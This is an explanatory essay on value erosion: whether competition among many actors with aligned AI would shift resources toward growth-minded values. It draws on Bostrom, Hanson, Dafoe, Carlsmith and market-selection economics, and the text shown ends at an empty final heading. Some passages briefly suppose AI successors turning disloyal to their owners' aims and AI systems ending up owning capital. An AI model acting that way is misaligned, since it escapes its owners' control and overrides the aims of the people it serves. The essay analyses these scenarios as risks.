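# Would competition erode good values in a world of many actors with aligned AI?

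## What is the worry, and what does it assume about AI?

Value erosion is a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential value that could result from competition, if actors who care about little besides growth end up with most of the resources. These actors might be states, firms, political or religious groups, rich individuals, or AI systems that work for any of these. It is enough for some actors to give up leisure, reflection or moral limits, grow faster as a result, and face no one able to stop them, even if nobody is malicious and no machine malfunctions.

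The worry is that good values would lose ground in a multipolar world, where several independent actors hold power and none can impose rules on all the others, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. The worry is clearest if we assume that engineers have learned to build aligned AI, meaning AI systems that reliably pursue the goals of the person or group they serve, whatever those goals are. The alternative to a multipolar world is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes as a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but Bostrom also counts a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widespread moral code that provides for its own enforcement.

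### The argument

Five premises lead to that conclusion:

1. Several independent actors hold power, and none can impose rules on all the others.
2. The actors differ in what they value, and they pass their values on to their successors or copies.
3. The resources they want are scarce, so one actor's gain limits what the others can have.
4. Gains build on themselves: whoever holds more can use it to acquire still more.
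5. Some of the things people value cost growth, so an actor that gives them up grows faster than one that keeps them.

If these conditions persist, actors that have given up the things that slow their growth will hold a growing share of all resources. The future then depends mostly on their aims, regardless of what the majority wanted at the start. Selection here means that actors with certain values come to hold more resources because they grow faster and pass those values on.

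The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, stated similar premises for the special case of settling other stars. He assumed that settlers' values either vary or can change, that colonies act on their own preferences, and that whoever reaches a star first keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights at the frontier. He presented these as common assumptions but not the only reasonable ones. Either variation or change is enough, so a population that starts with uniform values still meets the condition if the values of later generations drift. Bostrom argues that the variation already exists, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure if doing so helped them multiply.

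The worry depends largely on how independently the actors behave. Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of strategies among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete with little coordination. On Bostrom's account, one country could not escape this competition by protecting leisure or art inside its own borders, because it would grow more slowly than its less scrupulous rivals and selection would then act between countries.

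The process favours particular values over time because gains compound. If luck decided each contest, or if winning one didn't help an actor win the next, resources would change hands without any lasting trend towards those values.

The premise that some valued things slow growth is the hardest to assess in general. Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, an essay on how societies might manage the arrival of advanced AI, reached it by generalising from safety. When safety reduces performance, intense competition pushes developers to neglect safety. A trade-off between performance and any other human value should have the same effect on that value, and Dafoe suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. But this argument applies only where there is a trade-off. Car buyers pay extra for safety, so a carmaker can gain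 by providing it. Bostrom points out that whether a value helps its holders compete can also change over time. A taste for humour, games, love and dancing helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that it will go on helping.

The argument is conditional, and its proponents mostly present it that way. Bostrom says he does not claim that his bleak scenarios will happen. He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that because evolution has so far led to minds, knowledge and rising living standards, it will continue to produce good outcomes.

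### What alignment removes, and what it leaves

In the best-known account of risk from AI, people build a system far more capable than themselves, its goals differ from theirs, and they lose control of it. Assuming that AI is reliably aligned rules out that danger, but it doesn't improve the owners' goals, so an aligned system would serve a ruthless owner as faithfully as a kind one.

Dafoe distinguishes structural risks from misuse and accidents, which are the focus of many analyses of AI risk. Misuse means that someone uses a system unethically, and accidents are harms a developer could have foreseen or prevented. In both cases, someone's better motives or greater competence would have averted the harm. With structural risks, it is hard to find any such person. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare and climate change, and no single inventor or driver could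 have prevented these by being more careful. The erosion of values through competition is also a structural risk. Each actor may respond sensibly to the pressure it faces, with AI systems that work as intended, and the combined result may still be one that few of them wanted.

An actor with good values may face two kinds of disadvantage. The first is what AI researchers call the alignment tax, the extra expense of getting a system to pursue the intended goal and not a cruder substitute. For example, a company that wants its system to benefit readers spends more than one that wants clicks, because benefit is harder to measure. Better alignment techniques can shrink this expense, perhaps to nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes it from a disadvantage that comes from the content of the values themselves. An owner who forbids her AI systems to lie will lose some negotiations to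 an owner who allows it, even if her systems obey her perfectly.

Alignment may also make values more durable. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that AI systems don't have to age or die, that error correction could preserve even complex values indefinitely, and that an owner might reset a system whose goals had drifted. This would help a civilisation that had settled on good values and faced no rivals. The effect is less clear in a world of many actors, because the same techniques would also preserve the values of the most single-minded ones, and selection works best on traits that are passed on unchanged.

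### Labour, values and the things valued

Carlsmith expects biological human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive in nearly every task as technology approaches its limits, but he treats this as separate from, and less fundamental than, the worry that competition will erode good values. To show why, he distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a parent hires a security guard to protect her children, for example, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for her children directs it, and the children are what she values.

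In ordinary working life, human labour, human values and the human lives they serve are closely linked, because most people work to benefit themselves and their families. In a world of aligned AI, machines could do the earning, negotiating and fighting, while human values set their aims and people benefit. People who could not hold down any job might still own a great deal and decide how to spend it, so human labour could lose the competition without human values losing too.

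The picture is an idealisation, as Carlsmith stresses. Real people's values and abilities are not neatly separated, and a person who hands every decision to an assistant may find it hard to say whose values the assistant now serves. But even a perfect separation would leave a problem, as the household with the guard shows. The parent cannot use the money she spends on raising her children to acquire more property. A neighbour with equally good guards and nobody to look after can spend everything on acquiring property. The two households have the same quality of labour and differ only in what they want.

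### Races nobody wants and selection that somebody does

Writers on this subject often conflate two problems that call for different remedies. One is the negative-sum race, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. The standard example is an arms race. Each of two states builds weapons because the other does, their relative strength stays about the same, and both would rather have kept smaller arsenals and spent the savings on something else. An agreement to do so is hard to reach because neither can trust the other to keep it.

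Competition between AI companies may be a negative-sum race. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which firms see enormous value in being first to build artificial general intelligence, while unsafe development carries some chance of catastrophe. In the model, intense competition can make the race riskier. The race is negative-sum if every firm would accept a rule that slowed all of them equally, and the task is then to write and enforce that rule.

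Selection between values differs from an arms race because one party gains from the contest by its own standards. An actor that wants only to expand, which the literature calls a locust, might compete with one that wants to fill its territory with good lives. The locust gives up nothing it cares about by racing, so it gains nothing from an agreement to slow down. Better treaties and inspections might end an arms race, but they would not resolve this conflict, because mistrust is not the obstacle to agreement. The other actors would have to prevent a locust from arising, keep it from growing, or find a way to match it.

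In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) collected many examples of multipolar traps, situations in which competitors can sacrifice some other value to do better at whatever the competition rewards. He argues that those who make the sacrifice prosper and those who refuse die out, until everyone is worse off with roughly the same relative standing as before. The shared loss makes this a negative-sum race. The race also selects against those who refuse, and the survivors may include some who never minded the sacrifice.

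One process can turn into the other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that when one group adopts some advantage, all the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group. Actors who adopt it reluctantly are in a race they would be glad to see end. If the race goes on and reluctance slows them down even slightly, they become a smaller share of all actors.

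### Two ways to lose

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they keep conscious experience and keep doing things worth doing for their own sake. He says more single-minded rivals could outcompete them in two senses. In the usual biological sense, the rivals gradually obtain the resources the eudaemonic agents started with, and the eudaemonic agents die out. In the second sense, the eudaemonic agents survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, but their share of the total population and of the world's wealth keeps falling.

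He doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property forever. Even if it could, he would call the result a disaster because of the lost opportunity. Suppose a eudaemonic community lives securely around one star while its rivals settle the rest of the galaxy. Nobody has robbed or harmed the community, but all the worthwhile lives that the other stars could have supported are lost.

However, eudaemonic agents can still gain when their share of resources falls. Bostrom allows that agents with no inner life, such as property-owning robots, could benefit them by increasing total resources. A tenth of an economy that has grown a hundredfold is ten times the whole original economy. The falling share matters when rivals take resources that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have reached. The largest of these is the cosmic commons, the resources in space that no one yet owns. Secure property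 rights on Earth would therefore keep good values from dying out, but would not protect their share of future resources.

### Value erosion and evolutionary futures

The term value erosion comes from Dafoe, who described it fairly narrowly as competition spreading forms of life that lock in bad values. These forms of life include countries, companies and autonomous AI systems. Assadi ties the term to existential risk, which covers both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and any permanent and drastic reduction of its potential. On this broader reading, which is now the more useful one, value erosion is such a reduction caused by competitive pressure. Even a pleasant future would qualify if it fell far enough short of what was possible.

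Assadi's own term, "evolutionary future", implies no such judgement. It means a future in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result must have large and lasting differences from what would have happened if the dominant actors had been able to choose the world's course before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied does not count, because the parties could have agreed to it. Competition that someone set up on purpose does not count either, such as when a government lets firms compete because it wants cheaper goods.

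That test does not cover whether the outcome is good. The actors might have chosen badly, and competition might lead to something better than they would have chosen. Concluding that an evolutionary future would lead to value erosion requires two further claims, that what competition rewards differs to some degree from what is good and that the best possible futures are drastically better than the merely good ones. Assadi finds both plausible and leaves open how good or bad an unchosen future would be.

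The argument is older than the current concern with AI. In 1998 Hanson worked out how space settlers would behave if only the fastest reached the frontier, in order to improve the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Bostrom turned the idea into a warning about human values in 2004. According to Assadi, Carl Shulman was the first to make the main reply, in 2012, that actors with good values could compete as hard as anyone and pursue their own ends once they were safe. Alexander's 2014 essay brought the theme to many readers. Dafoe's 2020 essay discussed it as "value erosion" and credited Bostrom, Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Dafoe (2022) listed value erosion from competition as one of four clusters of risk from AI. Assadi then asked what could prevent an evolutionary future, and named world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage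 of defence over attack. In 2025 Carlsmith distinguished the question from technical alignment and from the fate of human labour. Carlsmith considered it hardest for values that would put their holders at a disadvantage even if the parties had negotiated an end to every wasteful race.

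## How does selection change which values hold the resources?

Competition can move resources towards growth-minded values in three ways. Actors who hold such values can outgrow everyone else. Actors with other values can give up aims that slow their growth, because they expect to fall behind otherwise. And an actor's values can change, so that it wants wealth or power for its own sake rather than as a means to other goals.

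### Outgrowing, cutting back and changing from within

Outgrowing a rival is slow, because the advantage builds only through compounding. A state that spends a tenth of its income on parks, festivals and elderly care might take a very long time to lose most of its share of resources to an equally capable state that invests everything.

Bostrom argues that powers that expect to lose the contest may cut back on the activities they value before any rival has overtaken them, so changes that would otherwise take a long time could appear at once. Planners in the state with festivals might project their rival's growth and cancel the festivals this year. The citizens would still want festivals and would bring them back if the threat disappeared, but if it never does, they may survive only by suppressing that wish forever. How much they give up depends on what would happen if they fell behind. They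 might accept owning a smaller share of a richer world, but not becoming weak enough to be invaded.

Values can also change inside an actor. A founder might start a company to pay for a hospital, spend thirty years thinking about market share, and end up caring about it for its own sake. A population's values could shift too, without anyone changing their mind. If a firm runs many slightly different digital workers and copies the most productive ones, Assadi suggests, later generations might have more focus, more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming. He explains that this kind of change is hard to reverse because, even if competition ends and the survivors can choose their future freely, they will choose it with values that competition has already altered.

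This third route doesn't need any difference in growth. Bostrom notes that if some eudaemonic agents become growth-minded, or have growth-minded offspring, the eudaemonic population lasts only if at least as many agents change in the other direction. Suppose both kinds grow equally fast, but 1% of eudaemonic agents change in each generation and none change back. After 100 generations, about 37% of the original eudaemonic population's descendants still have its values, and after 500 generations, less than 1% do.

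### The arithmetic of a small cost

A simple calculation shows how much a growth disadvantage matters. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Two actors start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows at a rate g for a time T, which multiplies its wealth by a total factor R = e^(gT). The other has values that lower its growth rate by a fraction c, so its wealth multiplies by e^((1−c)gT), which equals R^(1−c). Its final share of their combined wealth is

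R^(1−c) / (R + R^(1−c)) = 1 / (1 + R^c).

| Total growth R | c = 1% | c = 10% | c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 48% | 33% | 3% |
| 10^6 | 47% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10^30 | 33% | 0.1% | almost nothing |

A millionfold increase in wealth takes about twenty doublings. An increase of 10^30 takes about a hundred, which is hard to imagine without settling a great deal of space. An actor that gives up a tenth of its growth rate would hold a fifth of the wealth after the millionfold increase and a thousandth after the 10^30 increase, though in the second case it would still be 10^27 times richer than when it started.

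The time T drops out of the result, so faster growth brings the outcome sooner but doesn't change it. The outcome depends on the total amount of growth and on a burden that continues for as long as growth does. An actor that gives away half its wealth at the start and then reinvests everything ends with a third of the total, whether R is a thousand or 10^30. A commitment of fixed size also takes up little of a growing actor's wealth in the long run. Keeping the Earth as a garden would be a heavy burden for an actor that owned only the Earth, but hardly any for one that owned a thousand stars.

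The same values also have to remain at a competitive disadvantage for a long time. Assadi argues that rapid technological change has interrupted selection in recent history, because practices that give an advantage at one level of technology lose it at the next before they spread everywhere. If technology eventually stops changing, selection would have time to finish. The survival of many uncompetitive customs today is therefore weak evidence that they could survive indefinitely.

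A large head start delays the decline of costly values but doesn't prevent it. If the actor with costly values begins with 99% of the wealth and c is 10%, it still has about 96% after millionfold growth, but only about 9% after growth by a factor of 10^30. So if decent values are costly, they may not prevail in the long run just because most people hold them.

When growth ends, each owner's share of resources stays fixed, as long as owners keep their property and live within their income. A world that soon reached its physical limits could therefore preserve most of its initial mixture of values, even if some of them were a competitive disadvantage.

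### What economists have proved about markets

The calculation takes the growth rates as given, but economists have tried to work out which actors would do best when they all trade with one another. They began with firms. In the 1950s Milton Friedman and others defended the assumption that firms maximise profits by arguing that those that don't will lose resources and disappear, whatever their managers intend. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a survey of the field, reports that this argument can fail in formal models. In a model by Dutta and Radner, firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay, and so do the most for their owners, will almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules may last for ever. If new firms are varied enough, practically all the firms left after a long time will be ones that did not maximise profits.

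More is known about traders in financial markets. In 1992 Blume and Easley studied traders who follow fixed rules about how much to save and how to divide their savings among assets. A trader whose rule gives the highest expected growth in wealth share eventually owns everything. This trader must save at least as large a fraction as anyone else and spread the savings across possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. This is a version of the Kelly rule, which gamblers use to make their money grow as fast as possible over many bets. Some rational traders lose everything to traders whose rules no rational person would choose.

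Sandroni showed in 2000 that if some traders have correct expectations and all are equally patient, only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a more general result for any outcome in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. In the simplest version, where chance events are independent and have fixed probabilities, each trader has a survival index:

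s = log β − I.

Here β is the trader's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight she gives to satisfaction one period from now compared with satisfaction today. I measures the error in her beliefs. To calculate it, one multiplies each possible event's true probability by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the one she believes, then adds up the results. It is zero only if her beliefs are exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes, meaning her consumption falls towards zero.

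Patience and accuracy can substitute for each other. Suppose traders bet on a fair coin. One knows it is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95, so her index is about −0.051. Another thinks heads comes up 60% of the time. This error lowers his index by about 0.020, but his discount factor is 0.98, so his index is about −0.041. Because his index is higher, he ends up with everything, even though he is wrong about the coin.

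The result needs strong assumptions. The traders live forever, never change their preferences and keep every contract, so nobody steals or defaults. Markets are complete, so people can trade claims on every possible event. Total resources stay between fixed limits, so there is no frontier to settle. Even without war, theft or changing preferences, less patient traders lose their share of consumption to more patient ones. Suppose two traders have correct beliefs, logarithmic utility and discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95, and start with equal consumption. The less patient one has about 26% of their joint consumption after 100 periods and 0.5% after 500, because she voluntarily sells claims on her future income to consume more now. Shares can therefore keep changing after growth has ended if owners are free to sell or borrow against what they own.

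We can infer almost nothing from these theorems about what the winners will want. The model has a single consumption good, and the survival index doesn't include the satisfaction a trader gets from it. A trader who spends his wealth on hospitals will do as well as one who spends it on luxuries for himself if they are equally patient and accurate. The winners also don't hoard forever, because every trader in the model wants to consume. The values at a disadvantage are those that call for early spending, whether to relieve suffering today or to indulge oneself.

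This neutrality between aims is weaker in an economy that grows without limit. Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed that markets still eliminate inaccurate traders if either total resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but that the result doesn't extend much further. Relative risk aversion also measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. In a growing economy, people whose wants are soon satisfied expect to have plenty later, so they see less reason to save. Blume and Easley's survey includes a case where this changes which trader wins. Doubling consumption halves the value of a little more for one trader, whose discount factor is 0.95, and cuts it to a quarter for another, whose discount factor is 0.97. The second trader wins if the economy isn't growing, because he is more patient, but loses if it grows by 3% a period. At 30% growth, differences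 in how soon traders' wants are satisfied would outweigh most differences in patience. Rapid growth can therefore favour insatiable values, which makes the theorems somewhat more consistent with the worry about locusts, although an insatiable trader might still want to fill the world with happy people.

When markets are incomplete, a false belief can increase a trader's share of wealth. In an example from the survey, two traders save by buying an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other believes that it triples. The optimist saves more because of his mistake, and the realist has no way to bet against him. The realist's share of their joint wealth falls from half in the first period to about 2.5% in the tenth. Blume and Easley compare saving and investment rules to an organism's visible traits, which natural selection acts on directly, regardless of their causes.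 Selection can therefore favor someone who saves because of a false belief just as it can favor someone who saves out of concern for the future.

Market selection may also be too slow to matter on familiar timescales. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) studied a growing economy in which some investors are wrong about the average growth rate. It found that these investors cannot survive forever if everyone has the same preferences, but that eliminating them takes an extremely long time with realistic numbers. If preferences vary even slightly, an investor who is persistently and badly wrong can come to dominate the market.

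Selection also favours patience in models of biological inheritance. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models natural selection in a population that grows to the limit its environment can support. The people who remain act as if they value every future generation's wellbeing as much as their own. The economist Jason Collins, summarising the model in *Natural selection and saving*, writes that it also implies that harsh environments favour a taste for work and for accumulating capital.

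In *Evolved Preferences*, a post to an internet mailing list, Hanson (1997) used this work and Blume and Easley's 1992 paper to predict our descendants' values. He argued that sexual reproduction favours caring half as much about each generation as about the one before it, and that other ways of passing on information would favour much longer horizons. He expected future beings to be very patient and risk-averse, with accurate beliefs. He attributed the halving to Hansson and Stuart, although their abstract describes people who don't discount the future at all. On either account, reproduction by copying would favour patience.

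### Saving after full automation

For most people today, differences in saving matter less than differences in pay. That could change if machines did all the work. In their late-2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that inequality from saving has so far corrected itself. As savers build more machines, there are fewer workers to operate each one, so the return on machines falls and wages rise. Once machines can operate themselves, additional ones remain useful without more workers, so this correction stops.

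Trammell and Patel then consider the distribution of income. If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and had no sudden gains or losses, inequality would settle at a high level. They suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But if some people persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, their incomes grow without limit relative to everyone else's. The illustration above closely fits this case. When all income comes from capital and everyone earns the same return, an owner's wealth grows at that return multiplied by the fraction of income she saves, so someone who spends a tenth of her income has a c of 10%.

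In Trammell and Patel's account, the people who eventually own most of the world would be patient and invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, like the winners in the market theorems. They would also start out very rich and be able to bind themselves and their heirs to the same behaviour. Heirs have often squandered family fortunes, and a family that did so after full automation could hardly ever recover, because it would have no wages to rebuild from. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more use of trusts, and perhaps of AI agents, that keep heirs from spending the capital.

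Some of these patient owners might be charities. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, which Trammell and Patel think would hardly restrain them if returns were many times higher. But the requirement could still matter if foundations compete with owners who spend nothing. At a return of 30%, a foundation that paid out 5% would grow at about 25% a year. If it started with the same wealth as an owner who reinvested everything, its share of their combined wealth would fall from half to about 9% by the time the other owner's wealth had grown a millionfold.

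Owners may differ in their returns as well as their saving rates. Trammell and Patel argue that the rich will probably keep earning higher returns, because some of the fastest-growing private companies accept only large investors. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes lasting differences in returns because they exist in real data. In the model, wealth concentrates at the top because of these differences, even though there is a limit on how much capital alone can raise output. Such differences would put a benevolent owner at a disadvantage only if her values kept her out of the best investments, and otherwise they favour whoever is already rich.

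Governments could stop the wealth of the most frugal from outgrowing everyone else's. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing capital, capping inheritances or requiring everyone to spend a minimum each year. But they note that if a government permanently capped the ratio between the highest and the median income, the future might belong to the groups with the highest birth rates, since selection would then act on how many children people want rather than how much they save.

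The blogger Zvi objected to Trammell and Patel's essay in *Dos Capital*, complaining that economic arguments about AI often rest on assumptions that their proponents don't state or even notice. A reader commenting below the essay predicted that AI systems, not the heirs of today's rich, would end up owning the capital. Reliable alignment would remove much of that concern, but it wouldn't address the reader's other criticism, that the essay treats people's preferences as fixed when culture constantly reshapes them. Trammell and Patel also decline to estimate how long growth would last, which is the quantity that matters most in the arithmetic.

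### Can values escape competition for good?

Both the market theorems and the forecasts about saving assume that owners keep the values they start with. If advanced technology made that true, competition might stop favouring some values over others, because actors with good values could compete as hard as anyone and spend their gains later, as Shulman proposed. The future would then reflect whatever mixture of values existed when they became fixed.

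The main objection is that keeping values fixed puts an actor at a disadvantage to those who don't need to. An owner who cares what her successors want must check each new design before giving it power, while an owner who is content with any powerful successor can put it to work immediately. If the two started with equal wealth and the checks reduced the careful owner's growth rate by only 1%, she would hold a third of their combined wealth by the time the other's had grown by a factor of 10^30. The same problem arises without AI. A ruler who founds colonies only where he can be sure of their loyalty will found fewer of them, and a believer who fears that study might weaken her faith will learn less.

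A careless actor also risks losing resources to successors that don't share its aims. Suppose a careful actor grows at 10% a year and keeps all its successors loyal. A careless one grows at 11%, but each year 2% of what it controls passes to successors that want something else. The careless actor's original values then gain resources at only about 9% a year, more slowly than the careful actor's. But if the disloyal successors grow as fast as the loyal ones, the whole group still grows at 11% and the careful actor's share still falls, so careless actors can displace careful ones without preserving their own values. The actors that do best may be those that check their successors somewhat, but less thoroughly than they could, which would leave enough variation for selection to continue.

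Several technical arguments suggest that values could remain separate from competition indefinitely. One is that engineers could store an AI system's goals in a separate component and leave it unchanged while they improve everything else. Current systems aren't divided this way, and even in one that was, the same stored goal might lead to different behaviour once the system understood the world differently. Another argument is that a mind at any level of intelligence can in principle have almost any goal. This means that capable minds with good values could exist, but those values might still be harder to pass on than others.

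Error correction could keep copies faithful, but Bostrom thinks the results would be much harder to predict if minds learn, acquire new abilities or combine parts from different sources. Preventing every unwelcome change might require a static society that bans experiments and reorganisation, which he considers undesirable in itself. Resetting systems that drift, as Assadi suggests, would help, but only if owners noticed the drift and were willing to discard what the systems had learned since their last reset.

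The strength of this objection depends on what aligned AI can do. If an aligned system can design a more capable successor and guarantee its loyalty without extra time or resources, careless owners lose most of their advantage. If each new kind of mind needs fresh testing, careless owners keep their advantage as long as new kinds appear. The advantage would probably be largest where unclaimed resources are plentiful and designs are unfamiliar, because an actor that moves early can gain a great deal there. Actors gain less from haste where every resource has an owner and technology has stopped changing. Even perfect control over AI systems wouldn't stop their owners from changing their own minds.

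History offers only weak evidence about how strictly an actor should preserve its values to succeed. The societies that worked hardest to control their members' beliefs are not the most powerful ones today, which suggests that rigidity is a competitive disadvantage, but those societies differed from their rivals in many other ways. Even if values always affect how well actors compete, more than one outcome is possible. Actors adapt largely to one another, so several different mixtures of values could each be stable once established. In biology, some traits have persisted for hundreds of millions of years despite harsh competition.

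## Would copyable minds bring back subsistence living, or would abundance prevent it?

Actors can get ahead of competitors by multiplying as well as by saving. But if their numbers grow faster than total wealth, each individual becomes poorer. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population growth keeps wages near subsistence, the lowest income on which people can survive and raise families. A return to subsistence would leave people little to spend on leisure, art or helping strangers, and those who kept spending on them might not survive.

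Income per head is total output divided by population, so it rises only while output grows faster than population. If output grows by 3% a year, income per head doubles in about 35 years when population grows by 1% a year, but halves in about 36 years when population grows by 5%.

Bostrom attributes the rising incomes of the last two centuries partly to two limits on population growth. People in rich countries want far fewer children than they could support, and humans reproduce slowly, since a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. He doubts that the preference for small families would last forever. If technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of contraception, and cultures that favour large families might spread even sooner.

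Digital minds would not face the biological limits on how fast humans can multiply. An upload, or brain emulation, is software that models a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. A copy of an upload needs no childhood or schooling, because it starts with everything the original knows. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less, faster than any economy could grow.

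He concludes that a government could not both guarantee every upload an income and let uploads copy themselves freely. Suppose an economy produces $100 trillion a year and its government promises each upload $10,000 a year. With a thousand uploads, the promise costs $10 million a year. If the uploads double in number every week, it costs more than the whole economy produces after 24 weeks. If output also doubled every year, the money would last about three days longer. Cutting the payment to $1,000 would gain a little over three weeks. The scheme fails because each copy adds a new claim, so a government could avoid the problem by paying a fixed sum to each original person and letting her divide it among her copies.

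### Hanson's economy of emulated minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if engineers learned to emulate brains before they could write human-level AI from scratch. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about having copies of herself. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

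Copying continues until lawyers' wages fall to about the lowest level that any capable upload will accept. Even if most uploads refuse to make copies on those terms, a few willing ones are enough to bring wages down, as long as they cannot conspire to keep wages high. The total number of lawyers rises, but many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of one person make up a large fraction of the new workforce.

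Lenders would speed up the selection by seeking out capable people with the most extreme and adaptable values, who would be most likely to repay. But Hanson does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Those that copied themselves simply because they liked having copies would become numerous for a while, then lose ground to those that invested in skills, or in rest that made them more productive. Selection would eliminate spending that did not pay for itself in the long run. It would also favour a relaxed attitude to death, because an upload that thinks losing a short-lived copy is not much worse than forgetting a drunken party can take profitable risks that others would refuse.

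In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) worked out this world in much more detail, calling an emulation an "em". He expects almost all wages to fall to no more than roughly four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once engineers have scanned about a thousand people and found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. Most would be temporary copies made for a short task. The economy might double every few weeks, because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines. But this growth would do little to raise a typical em's income, because so much of it would consist of additional ems.

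Ems would be poor in that they would earn little more than it costs to run them. Hanson points out that they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion or pain, and could spend their leisure in spectacularly comfortable and beautiful virtual worlds. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib when the book came out, called Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans but agreed that it would apply to minds that can be copied like software.

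### Is the present a "dream time"?

Hanson's larger historical claim does not depend on emulation. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that people today are rich enough to act on false beliefs and impractical values without suffering much for it. For instance, they have fewer children than they can afford and buy medicine that doesn't make them healthier. He expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence, behave in ways that suit their circumstances, be "basically happy", and remember our era as a brief exception.

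Hanson supports the forecast by calculating that even if total income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years. That seems impossible, because our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Groups such as the Hutterites, a North American religious community with very large families, already grow much faster than their neighbours. Hanson argues that such groups will eventually outgrow the economy unless strong central controls prevent it.

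The calculation suggests that total income must eventually stop growing, but it doesn't show that income per head must fall. A population that stopped growing while it was rich could stay rich. The forecast therefore depends on the freedom to reproduce, and one reader commented on the essay that whoever is in charge would restrict reproduction wherever it caused problems. Hanson has also become less comfortable with the transition, admitting in *Dreamtime Drift*, almost fifteen years later, that he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return of selection might be.

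### Bostrom's two scenarios

Low wages might be tolerable if the minds that earned them had good lives. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two ways competition could take away those good lives too, while intelligence and technology kept advancing.

In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers gradually learn to isolate single mental faculties, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard are more productive because they can work with more other modules, so uploads have a reason to adopt them. An upload that needs to do its accounts can rent an arithmetic module and drop the skill. Later it rents a language module, and finally an executive module that reads the upload's goals and makes its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves,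 like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient, and over time their competitors displace them.

This leaves a world of modules and combinations of modules, some much more intricate than a human mind but organised completely differently. Bostrom suggests it might be that none of them are conscious. We usually assume that a corporation has no experiences beyond those of the people in it, and the same could be true of these combinations, which would have no people in them. Such a society could be enormously rich and capable with nobody to benefit. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as long as the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

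Bostrom acknowledges that several steps in this story are uncertain. An arithmetic module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and the most efficient arrangement might then be a bundle about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to count on this. The human mind may be the best design only for brains made of human nerve cells, which cannot copy their skills or exchange large amounts of data with one another. Nobody knows which of the alternative designs would be conscious.

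In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, friendship, parenting and sport among the things people enjoy for their own sake. If these activities stopped helping minds to compete, the most successful workers might do only repetitive work that slightly improves some measure of output. Some play and art might survive as a way for minds to advertise their abilities, although an audit might demonstrate those abilities more efficiently.

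Endless work might not feel as bad to the workers as it sounds. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, warns against assuming that an emulation would feel as we would if we had to work constantly and never saw our loved ones again. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of the same part of the book, lists reasons for uncertainty: employers would probably choose minds that like work, there would be no injuries, and happiness might or might not make workers more productive. Caplan similarly predicts, in another piece for Econlib, that people would copy the most robot-like humans. Hanson's 12-hour workdays would also leave half of each day for other things. But even contented workers would have lost most of the activities on Bostrom's list.

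Reliably aligned AI would change the outsourcing scenario considerably. If a conscious owner rents unconscious modules to do her accounts and negotiate for her, she still enjoys what they earn. The harm comes only if she also gives up the part of herself that enjoys it. Keeping her alive and conscious costs a roughly fixed amount, which soon becomes negligible as her fortune grows, so competition would put little pressure on her to save that money. But if conscious workers cost more to run, insisting that all her workers be conscious would put her at a lasting disadvantage.

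### The case for abundance

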